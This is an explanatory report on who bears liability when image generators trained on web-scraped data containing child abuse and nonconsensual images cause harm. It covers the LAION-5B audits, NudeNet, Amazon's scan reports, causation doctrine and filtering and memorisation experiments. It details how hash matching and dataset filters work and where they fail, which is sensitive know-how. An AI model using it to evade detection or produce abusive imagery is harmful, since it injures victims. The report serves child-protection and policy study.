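# Who is responsible for harm from AI models trained on abuse images or nonconsensual images

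## How abuse images reach a model, and what it means to share liability

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written description into a picture. Companies and researchers train them on very large collections of captioned images, which software gathers mostly from the public web. Some of these collections have contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. US statutes call it child pornography. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, detected many hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used in training the popular generator Stable Diffusion. Web-scale datasets can also include nonconsensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude images of a person made, shared or used without that person's consent.

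Some people now use image generators to make new sexual images of real children and adults, and victims have sued AI companies, including xAI and Stability AI. Deciding who is responsible for the harm is hard because many parties can be involved between the original photograph and the generated image. A dataset builder collects images, or links to images, and publishes them as training data. A trainer trains a model on a dataset. A deployer offers the trained model to the public, as a service or inside an app, and a user types the prompt that produces an image. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, also gave money to LAION.

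### From a web page to a list of links

Suppose someone uploads an abuse photograph to a website. The site may well be a popular one. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from sources including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The uploader has committed a crime, but the site's operator may not know about the photograph until someone complains or a scan finds it.

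Next, a crawler copies web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of some three billion pages about once a month. Its staff control how the crawler behaves, but nobody can read all the pages before the archive publishes them.

LAION, a German nonprofit, built its dataset from those snapshots. Its software searched the archived pages for the addresses of images with alt-text, a short description written for blind readers and search engines. LAION then downloaded the pictures from their original addresses. It used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each text matched its picture, and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. Just under 6 billion of the 50 billion images remained.

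The main test for entry was thus whether the text matched the image, and an abuse image with a fitting caption could pass it. Schuhmann and colleagues also ran a separate CLIP-based filter for illegal content and scored every entry for sexual content. They kept the images that scored as sexual, about 3% of the total, and left later users to decide whether to drop them. A published entry consists of an identifier, the image's address, the text, the image's dimensions, and scores for fit, sexual content and watermarks. No field records the age of anyone pictured or whether they consented.

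Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that a full-time worker who looked at each picture in LAION's dataset for one second would need 781 years. That helps excuse the lack of human review, but it is a weaker excuse for publishing without an automated check. LAION's leaders knew that their scrape might take in CSAM, according to a 404 Media report in the AI Incident Database that cites their public chats. Hash matching can find known abuse images without anyone viewing them, by comparing short digital fingerprints of files with the fingerprints of those images. LAION (2024) used it after Thiel's warning to remove suspect links without opening any of them. Nothing technical prevented the same check before publication, although LAION would have needed child-protection organisations to share their lists of fingerprints.

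### A list of links and a store of copies

LAION-5B contains the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation discarded the images after scoring them, and that anyone who wants them must download them again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) says datasets are usually published this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. It also points out that each downloader visits the addresses later than the dataset's builder did, and may find different content.

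A dataset builder that publishes only links may still have held copies of the images. When the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement, LAION did not dispute that it had made a copy, according to TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* reports that in December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court treated the download as a reproduction, but found that the exceptions for text and data mining allowed it. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The text and data mining exceptions are part of copyright law and do not permit anyone to copy CSAM.

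The trainer makes its own copies of the images and usually keeps them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed CSAM, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". But hosts sometimes take pictures down, so one trainer may have downloaded a picture that another could no longer find a year later. A link on the list is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a particular model trained on the image.

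LAION, which built the list, says it cannot act on old releases that still circulate through file-sharing networks. It also cannot name everyone who used them. Google has acknowledged using LAION's data for two of its image models, but other companies may have used it without saying so, as Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* notes.

### What training leaves in the model

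The trainer now has the photograph and its caption on disk. Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model uses the caption to try to predict that noise. The software compares the prediction with the noise it added, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. Over billions of pictures, the weights come to link words with shapes, colours and textures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) write this as *x* = *M*(*p*, *z*), where the model *M* turns a prompt *p* and a random starting pattern *z* into an image *x*.

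Training on a single photograph usually makes only a tiny change to a model's weights, which every other training photograph also changes. Kangxin's legal commentary *Getty Images v Stability* compares a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with a 3.44-gigabyte file of weights, some 64,000 times smaller. In that case, the English High Court held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion's weights were not infringing copies (Faegre Drinker, *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Gupta's *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) had argued that weights trained on CSAM in effect contain duplicates of it. As a general description of a model, that is hard to reconcile with the ruling or the difference in size. It may still hold for a few pictures, since models sometimes memorise individual training images.

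Deleting a photograph from the dataset after training does not change the model's weights. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) describe retraining from scratch without the harmful data as the gold standard for removing its influence, but add that the cost can be prohibitive.

A trainer's best chance to act comes before training, when it can still choose its dataset and drop entries. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended LAION-5B for academic use only, but Buschek and Thorp say the industry largely ignored this warning. Large trainers can and do scan their training data. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon removed suspected CSAM from its data before training and reported hundreds of thousands of items during 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.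 The company could not say where the items had come from, so investigators had no leads. It also said it had set its scanner to over-report, and Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, concludes that many of the reports probably did not involve CSAM.

Scanning has limits even when a company does it well. Hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified. Software classifiers can search for the rest, but they make mistakes. Kale and colleagues add that US law generally bars developers from holding CSAM and from deliberately generating it, so a developer cannot test its model by prompting it for such images. A company that can show it scanned its data therefore still cannot show that no abuse images remained.

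### From the model to a new image

A deployer that runs the model on its own servers can see what users ask for and what they get. It can block prompts, close accounts, report offenders and withdraw the model. That control ends when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) explain in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that users can then switch off the filters or train the model further, and that no central authority can stop them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a German study, warns that the original developer could still face prosecution for what others do with a released model.

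Open release also involves more parties. Someone adapts the model for sexual images, a hosting site distributes the adapted version, and a third party may build it into a nudify app, which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. The app's operator may know nothing about LAION or Common Crawl, but knows what the app is for. The user knows the most, including who is in the photograph, usually whether that person agreed, and what the new image is meant to show.

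### Three harms that need separating

One harm is the use of a person's abuse images in training. It happens when a builder or trainer copies and processes the images, even if the model never produces a sexual image of anybody. A user who never had the images plays no part in this harm.

Another is making new images of a known victim, someone the authorities have identified in abuse images already in circulation. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite reports of AI images with the likenesses of past victims, including children who have long been out of their abusers' reach. The likeness could in principle come from the original dataset, but in the cases that Kale and colleagues describe, offenders took a finished model and trained it further on a victim's images. Because the likeness in those cases came from the offender's own training data, a claim against the original trainer would need to show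 that its dataset contributed as well.

The last harm falls on people who may never have appeared in any dataset, such as a classmate, a colleague, or a child whose parents posted a holiday picture. A user supplies an ordinary photograph of the person, and the model uses its general ability to depict bodies to turn it into a sexual image. Creţu and colleagues note that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two without having seen any CSAM. This harm therefore does not depend on any particular abuse image in the training data. Whether abuse images make a model better at producing such pictures is a separate empirical question.

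### Why the law treats adults' images differently

Sexual images of adults can enter a dataset in the same way, as when a former partner posts a private photograph and a crawler collects it alongside commercial pornography. But a child cannot consent to sexual images, so whether the child agreed is legally irrelevant. In the United States, possessing such images is itself a crime, and the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that free speech protections do not cover them. Adults may generally make, keep and publish sexual images of themselves. Whether a sexual image of an adult is lawful depends on consent, and US statutes mostly target people who disclose or threaten to disclose such an image without consent, rather than everyone who holds a copy.

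A trainer can check its data against lists of known CSAM and delete what matches. Nonconsensual images of adults are harder to find, because a stolen photograph may look exactly like one that its subject sold, and LAION's entries don't show which is which. A trainer can still avoid most of the risk by leaving out sexual images, as LAION's own scores made possible, or by using only pictures that come with proof of consent.

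### The vocabulary of liability

Someone who sues over any of these harms must connect the defendant's conduct to the loss. A *but-for cause* is an act without which the harm would not have happened. If an upstairs tenant leaves a bath running and it floods the flat below, leaving it running is a but-for cause of the damage. A *proximate cause* is one close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability, usually because the harm was foreseeable. The tenant is liable for the downstairs neighbour's soaked piano, but not for the leg the neighbour breaks in a bus crash on the way to buy a replacement piano.

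A trainer that copied an abuse photograph is plainly a but-for cause of that copying. It is much harder to show that a nudified picture of a stranger would not exist if one photograph among billions had been missing from the training data, though courts have a doctrine, aggregate causation, for harms to which many small acts contribute. Proximate cause is also difficult to show because the user's deliberate crime comes between the company and the victim. The operator of a nudify app can hardly claim that crime was unforeseeable, but the compiler of a general research dataset has a better argument that it was.

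*Damages* are money that a civil court orders a defendant to pay the person who sued. In criminal cases, *restitution* is money that the court orders a convicted offender to pay the victim for losses, such as the cost of replacing a window that a burglar broke.

When several defendants are liable, the court must also decide how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose two drivers race and cause a crash that leaves a cyclist with a $10,000 loss. The court puts 70% of the fault on one driver and 30% on the other. Under *joint and several liability*, the cyclist can collect the full $10,000 from either driver. Under *several liability*, each driver owes only their own share, so if the driver who owes $7,000 has no money, the cyclist can collect only $3,000 from the other. A driver who has paid the full $10,000 can recover the other driver's share through *contribution*, a claim by one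 wrongdoer against another.

The user who makes an abusive image may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Several liability would then leave the victim to bear that user's share of the loss, which may be most of it. Joint and several liability would let the victim recover that share from any responsible company that the victim can find and a court can reach, even if the company played a small part in the harm.

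## What audits have found in training datasets

A victim who sues a dataset builder or a trainer must first show that abuse images were in the data. Most companies keep their training data private, so the public evidence comes from a few datasets that outsiders could download and check, and from companies' reports on their own scans.

### Checking images without looking at them

Most US researchers are not allowed to view CSAM, even to confirm what it is, so auditors rely on hash matching. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 identifies one exact file. If a website shrinks the picture or saves it again at lower quality, the hash changes, and a search for the original hash will miss the copy. A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so it can also match altered copies.

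Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used perceptual hash for detecting CSAM. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), the software converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, filters it, divides it into sections and takes measurements to produce a list of numbers. It reports a match if that list is close enough to the list for a known image. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent images. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes that high-volume services usually set a strict one. Microsoft keeps the details secret to stop offenders from evading the software, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing it.

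Auditors use classifiers to look for images that aren't on any list, scoring each image by how likely it is to be CSAM. OpenAI (2026) published a technical description of one such classifier in November.

### Thiel's search of LAION-5B

The best-known audit began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry in LAION-5B whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). PhotoDNA found no matches in the sample that Thiel's team at Stanford first received. But the sample led the team to work out how to search the rest of the dataset, Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

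Checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken about 37 years at the five queries a second that Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepts by default. So in September 2023 the team started with the entries most likely to contain CSAM, chosen by keyword and by the sexual-content scores that LAION had published with the dataset. The team sent the entries' web addresses to PhotoDNA, and Microsoft's servers fetched the pictures, so the researchers never downloaded them. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts may lawfully look at such images. The analysts removed false matches and noted where they could not judge a person's age.

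The team then looked for more matches using embeddings, the lists of numbers that LAION's software had used to represent each picture. Pictures of similar things have similar embeddings, so for each confirmed match the team also sent PhotoDNA the entries with the closest embeddings. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88. Only 43 of the 88 were different pictures, and some appeared up to eight times. A model is more likely to reproduce a picture that recurs in its training data.

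Two other checks covered what this search could miss. The team ran pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched through a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian analysts. This was the team's main way of finding abuse images that were not on any list. The team also compared exact hashes of known images, supplied by NCMEC, with file fingerprints in the dataset's metadata. This comparison did not need a working link, so it could identify pictures that websites had already taken down.

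By the end the team had 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts had validated 1,008 of them.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report appeared. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of such material. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair because the links stayed public in the meantime. But Thiel's team had reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which can get the images themselves taken down.

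The dataset was hard to clean because hosting sites keep a public record of every change. Deleting a few thousand links would, in effect, have published a directory of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that this had made him less hopeful about trimming the dataset, and told 404 Media that sites should stop offering it for download.

LAION got around the problem by removing the suspect links along with tens of millions of harmless ones. It released the resulting dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries. One version leaves out about 65 million entries that had a sexual-content score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in their text. A stricter version leaves out everything that scored above 0.45, about 176 million entries or 3% of the original. Anyone who wants either version must give an affiliation and agree to use it for research. Later research has built on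 the new release, including *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also wanted the "tainted models" already trained on the old data withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before LAION's announcement, the company Runway took down an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which Thiel's team had called the most popular model for making explicit images.

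### How many images there were

Three totals are in circulation, and each measures something different.

| Count | What it measures | Share of 5.85 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Suspected CSAM in Thiel's audit | 0.000055%, or one in 1.8 million |
| 1,008 | The part of those that outside experts validated | 0.000017%, or one in 5.8 million |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION removed after matching them against hash lists | 0.000038%, or one in 2.6 million |

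404 Media also mentions at least 2,000 entries confirmed by third parties, which does not fit the 1,008 it gives elsewhere.

Some of the 2,218 suspected instances that nobody validated may also have been abuse images. The Stanford Internet Observatory says the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", and analysts cannot examine a picture that is no longer online. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30% of the addresses his team checked no longer worked. He thought the true number was at least 30% to 50% higher than what the team had found, and his guess was two to five times higher. That guess implies between 2,000 and 16,000 images, depending on which count he meant.

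LAION disputes this, calling 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to CSAM known to its partners, and says this refutes talk of many thousands. But LAION's own figures give reason to doubt that the lists were close to complete. The Canadian Centre's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 entries, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, matched 18, and Thiel's matched 1,714. These add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links removed, so the three sets presumably overlap. But at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, must have matched only Thiel's hashes. If two expert organisations' lists missed that many suspect images, there were probably others that all three missed.

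LAION also relied on exact hashes, which don't match altered copies of an image. Thiel had given it 3,114 hashes, so at least 1,400 matched nothing in its records. Resizing or recompression may explain some of the missing matches.

LAION adds that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by the time it removed them. More of them still worked in 2022, so a trainer who downloaded the dataset's pictures then could have received more of the linked ones than someone downloading in 2024.

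The share is tiny on any of these counts. Muffett, in *Suffice it to say that everyone in possession of a copy*, compares it with the rodent droppings that US food regulators tolerate in flour, and argues, probably correctly, that no scraped dataset is likely to be entirely free of CSAM. But the share is tiny mainly because LAION collected billions of other pictures, which doesn't make a person whose abuse is in the data any better off.

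### What LAION knew before the audit

In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public Discord chat server how the group dealt with illegal content. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to such an image could probably count as illegal. He wrote that LAION had tried to remove such things, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out".

A more specific warning came in August 2022, when someone reported an entry related to paedophilia to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. A LAION-5B engineer replied in March 2023 that the link was dead, but removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Champandard told 404 Media that the seven-month delay was "highly questionable". According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), developers were pointing out some of the images in online forums from April 2023. But Margaret Mitchell, then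 Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. The warnings seem to have remained suspicions until Thiel's team got its first confirmed matches.

LAION says it built "rigorous filters" against illegal content, described them publicly in August 2021 and used them before release. It presents itself as a nonprofit with limited resources that cannot clean up the web alone. Thiel gives it some credit for trying, but in the interview with Hendrix he criticised the filter's keywords. One was "underaged", a legal concept that an image model has not learned to recognise and a word that people who post such material avoid. He said LAION could have filtered out effectively all the known images if it had consulted a child safety organisation.

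In December 2023 LAION was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, whose exact hashes later matched only 18 entries, while the Canadian Centre's matched 1,129. A dataset builder could therefore have followed an expert organisation's advice and still missed most of the known material because it used the less useful hash list. Perceptual hashing would have done better, but at far greater cost.

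LAION had less excuse after March 2023. By then it had computed exact hashes of the dataset's images to stop outsiders from slipping in altered ones, and in 2024 it used the same hashes to find the suspect links. For the nine months before Thiel's report, it therefore had the hashes and needed only the lists from child protection organisations to run the check.

All this is good evidence that LAION's leaders foresaw the risk, but not that they knew of a particular abuse image and left it in. Foreseeing a general risk matters for negligence, while criminal charges often require knowledge of the material itself.

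*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that when someone found their leaked medical records in LAION's dataset, one of its builders replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The published list does contain links rather than images, but LAION chose which links to include.

### Which models used the data

Thiel told Hendrix that the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including the entries that LAION had scored as sexual, and that thousands of later models probably derive from version 1.5. Stability AI told 404 Media that Runway had released version 1.5 and that Stability's own models used a filtered subset of the dataset. Its statement did not give the filter's threshold.

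Sources conflict on whether Google trained its Imagen generator on LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* lists Imagen, with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, among models whose makers disclose training on parts of the dataset. Google told 404 Media that Imagen had never used LAION-5B, and that only the first research version, which it never released, had used the older LAION-400M. Imagen's developers had audited LAION-400M and found pornography and racist slurs, according to the passages of Thiel's report in Tech Newsday's *Scraped images of sexually abused children found in AI training database* (2023). So at least one developer had documented serious problems in a LAION dataset well before Thiel did.

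### NudeNet, a dataset for detecting nudity

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity, often for content moderation. Using image matching and manual review, the Centre's staff found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of the images showed known victims, including Canadian and American survivors, according to the Centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*.

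That is about one image in a thousand, roughly 1,800 times the share of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because the Centre counted a wider range of material and its analysts could look at the pictures. The difference is still not surprising, since someone who sets out to collect nude pictures from the web without knowing who is in them will gather a higher share of abuse images than someone who collects pictures of everything. It is also reasonable to expect more care from someone collecting nude pictures.

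Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, had offered NudeNet since June 2019. Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contained the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloaded all of it received the abuse images too. The site stopped offering the identified images after the Centre sent a removal notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. The Centre reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used only the classifier or model. Researchers who used only the classifier or model may never have held an abuse image, but their work depended on a tool trained on such images.

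### Amazon's million reports

The largest number comes from Amazon, and it shows that counts of flagged items can be far too high. In 2025, Amazon's scans of AI training data flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, and the company reported all of them to NCMEC. Its staff later reviewed the items and confirmed 4,376. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter of 22 April that the other 99.6% were false positives and that it had withdrawn those reports.

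Amazon's loose matching threshold is defensible for cleaning data, since a developer loses little by discarding a million innocent pictures. Reporting every match to NCMEC without human review is harder to defend. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the files nor their hash values. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, called the reports "inactionable" in a Bloomberg story carried by The Star.

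The large number of reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different things. In July 2025 the New York Times presented 485,000 AI-related reports in six months as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 of these came from Amazon, none of which involved an AI-generated image. A press release for a Senate bill on CSAM in AI models cited the Times article.

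Amazon found 4,376 confirmed abuse images in data from the public web that it had meant to train on, more than four times the validated count for LAION-5B. It did not say how much data it had scanned, so nobody can calculate what share of it these images made up. It has not publicly named the websites or said who supplied the data. By April it had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", but it did not say how many.

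Google and OpenAI also said that their scans had turned up potential CSAM, which they reported. Meta said it scans its training data but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had made no such reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data during 2025 from sources other than Amazon, without naming the companies or the datasets. McNulty had earlier described the other companies' reports as few but detailed enough to pass on to the police.

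### Intimate images of adults and ordinary pictures of children

Nobody has produced a comparable count of nonconsensual intimate images of adults. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contains a lot of them, such as nude mirror selfies whose subjects mostly did not want them distributed. In a post that Muffett quotes, Thiel said there were many more of these images than CSAM images. His impression deserves weight because he searched the dataset most closely, but his methods measured only CSAM.

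*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) provides the closest thing to a measurement of nonconsensual images in a training dataset. It reports that 1.03% of the samples in CommonPool, another web-scraped research dataset, came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare labels as unsafe for work, a category that includes pornography. Much of that material may be consensual, and stolen pictures also appear on ordinary websites, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of nonconsensual images. Still, a builder could have removed many risky entries by checking their web addresses alone. NudeNet may well contain many stolen pictures of adults too, given where its images came from, but the published findings cover only minors.

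Human Rights Watch looked for ordinary family photographs in LAION-5B. In June 2024 its researcher Hye Jung Han reported finding 170 pictures of Brazilian children, with links that led to personal blogs and social media pages, according to Fortune (2024). A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported that Han had found 190 pictures of Australian children. Scripps News reports that Han had examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, which would be under 6,000 entries. The sample was almost certainly not random, so the count can't be used to estimate the total. Scaling it up would give at least 190 million pictures of Australian children, in a country of fewer than 30 million people. The finding shows only that such pictures were in the dataset and were easy to find.

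These photographs were not sexual, so even a perfect CSAM filter would not have removed them, and most were probably lawful to post. Human Rights Watch objects that nobody asked the children or their families for permission, and that AI tools trained on such pictures help people make deepfakes of other children. It sent LAION 399 links. LAION says that only some of them led to private information about children, though it removed every entry that matched one of the links.

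### From a dataset to a particular model

Once someone has verified the matches, an audit gives the minimum number of abuse images in a dataset. Any one company may have trained on fewer, because links stop working and companies often use only part of a dataset.

The filter a trainer used may matter most. LAION says that nearly all the suspect entries had a sexual-content score above 0.99 and that none scored below 0.95. If so, a trainer that dropped everything above 0.9 would have avoided all of them, and one that kept the sexual material would have downloaded every suspect picture still online. The scores probably don't separate the suspect entries that cleanly, because Thiel's team started with high-scoring entries and so was bound to find most of its matches there, and LAION's own log includes 92 of Thiel's samples that scored below 0.95. Even so, a company's statement that it trained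 on a "filtered subset" reveals little about its exposure to this material unless it also gives the threshold.

A claimant would therefore want the trainer's records, including which release it used, when it downloaded it, the filter settings and, ideally, hashes of the files it received. With those hashes, an expert could compare the training data with lists of known images even if the original links were dead. Outsiders rarely have such records. They could examine LAION-5B only because its builders had published it. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspects other generative models have the same problem to varying degrees. A company that has never disclosed its training data may be much harder to sue, even if its dataset is worse than LAION's.

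## Experiments on what abuse images add to a model

A trainer's records might prove that its model trained on particular abuse images. A victim who complains about a generated picture must still show that those images made a difference to it. The cleanest test would compare two models. One trains on the full dataset *D*, which includes a set *A* of abuse images, and the other trains on *D* without *A*, with everything else the same. If *P* is the chance that a model produces the harmful output from a given prompt, then:

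effect of the abuse images = *P*(trained on *D*) − *P*(trained on *D* without *A*)

If *P* falls to zero when the trainer leaves out *A*, the model could not have produced the output without the abuse images. If *P* falls from 20% to 15%, the abuse images made the output more likely. A researcher could also replace *P* with a measure of resemblance to test whether the abuse images made the output look more like a real victim's face.

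Almost nobody in the United States can lawfully test what abuse images add to a model. Kale and colleagues note that only law enforcement may generate CSAM to assess a model, and that agencies may lack the money or expertise to do so. Researchers therefore use lawful stand-ins, such as pictures of people wearing glasses, and their results apply to abuse images only by analogy.

### Combining concepts from separate pictures

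A model may be able to produce abusive images without having trained on any, because image generators can often combine things that never appeared together in their training data.

Kale and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to test whether a model can combine features that never appeared together in its training pictures. They trained small models on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and a varying number of pictures of people with glasses, none of them blonde. With 750 glasses pictures, about 0.1% of the output showed blonde people in glasses, and with 1,000 the share jumped to 1.5%. In a second test, with black hair, the team generated pictures using a method meant to reveal what the model could produce rather than what it usually produced. Black-haired people in glasses appeared 9% of the time with only 64 glasses pictures and 27% of the time with 250.

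So a model can produce a combination without direct examples of it, though these small models often failed. Two studies help to explain when this works. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that models got worse at unseen combinations as the researchers held more of them out of training, especially combinations involving the positions of objects. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. A web-scale dataset shows people of every age in a wide variety of clothes, poses and places, so one missing combination is probably an easier case than the ones these models failed on. However, both studies used controlled data far simpler than web photographs.

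### Removing children or nudity from the training data

Creţu and colleagues ran the most relevant test of filtering. They trained pairs of models from scratch, using Stable Diffusion's design. One model in each pair trained on a full dataset, and the other trained on the same dataset with most pictures of children removed. Everything else was the same, including the order of the pictures and the random noise. They used two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and one with 34.3 million LAION images with faces. They then prompted each model for a child wearing glasses and paid people to judge the results.

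To filter out pictures of children, the team compared more than 20 detectors and chose one that caught 94% of such pictures in the smaller dataset and 87% in the larger. The filtering removed more than a quarter of all the pictures, including many that showed no children, but missed about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

The filtered models could still produce the target. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needed 12 attempts with the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 with the one trained on the larger. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so these figures imply that about 23% and 30% of single attempts worked. With the unfiltered models, a user needed only a few attempts fewer.

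The raters estimated that the children in the unfiltered models' pictures were about seven and a half years old on average, and those in the filtered models' pictures about 15. Removing most pictures of children from the training data thus made the output less likely and made the children look older, but the filtered models could still produce it.

This filter removed far more than any CSAM filter would. If a model keeps much of its ability after losing about nine in ten pictures of children, deleting a few thousand abuse images from billions of pictures would probably not remove the general ability. But the pictures that the filter missed may have included some children in glasses, which would have given these models direct examples to learn from. Kale's models had no direct examples, and in the first test they rarely produced the combination. Neither team tested how much adding a small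 number of direct examples helped, though that comparison is the closest to what a court would need. Researchers could run it lawfully with the same stand-in.

There is less evidence about removing nudity. Stable Diffusion 2.x was trained without the images that LAION had scored as most sexual, but Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which those models still produced explicit pictures. They also describe a more drastic filter that worked better. Nichol and colleagues removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw a person, though few customers would want a general image generator with that limitation.

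Glasses are also an imperfect stand-in for abuse, because they change a face far less than abuse changes a scene, and most of the pictures in the glasses test showed clothed people or only faces. A model that combines these simpler concepts easily might still combine the concepts in abuse images badly. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this.

### Memorised pictures

A trainer may also be responsible for something more specific than a general ability. Models can memorise individual training pictures and later produce near-copies of them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) counts a generated picture as a near-copy if its distance from a training picture is at most 0.15, where

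distance = √( Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *d* ).

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are corresponding pixel values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the number of values in each picture. Identical pictures have a distance of 0.

The researchers took the 350,000 most-repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. Among these 175 million images, they found near-copies of 94 training pictures, or about one in 3,700 of those tried. Checking by eye raised the total to 109. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though the researchers had searched only among the most repeated ones.

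The abuse images that auditors found in LAION-5B seem to have been repeated far less often, at most eight times in the one segment with published figures. Stable Diffusion therefore probably did not memorise most of them, but a low number of copies does not rule it out. The same team tested Google's Imagen and recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-repeated pictures. It also recovered three of 500 pictures that were unusual for the dataset, and each of those three appeared only once. The same approach recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

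Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) offer part of an explanation in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. In their experiments, models needed about the same amount of training to produce good pictures whatever the size of the dataset, but the amount of training before they began to memorise grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. A trainer with a very large dataset can therefore stop well before memorisation becomes common, while one that runs many passes over a small dataset runs a much greater risk of memorisation.

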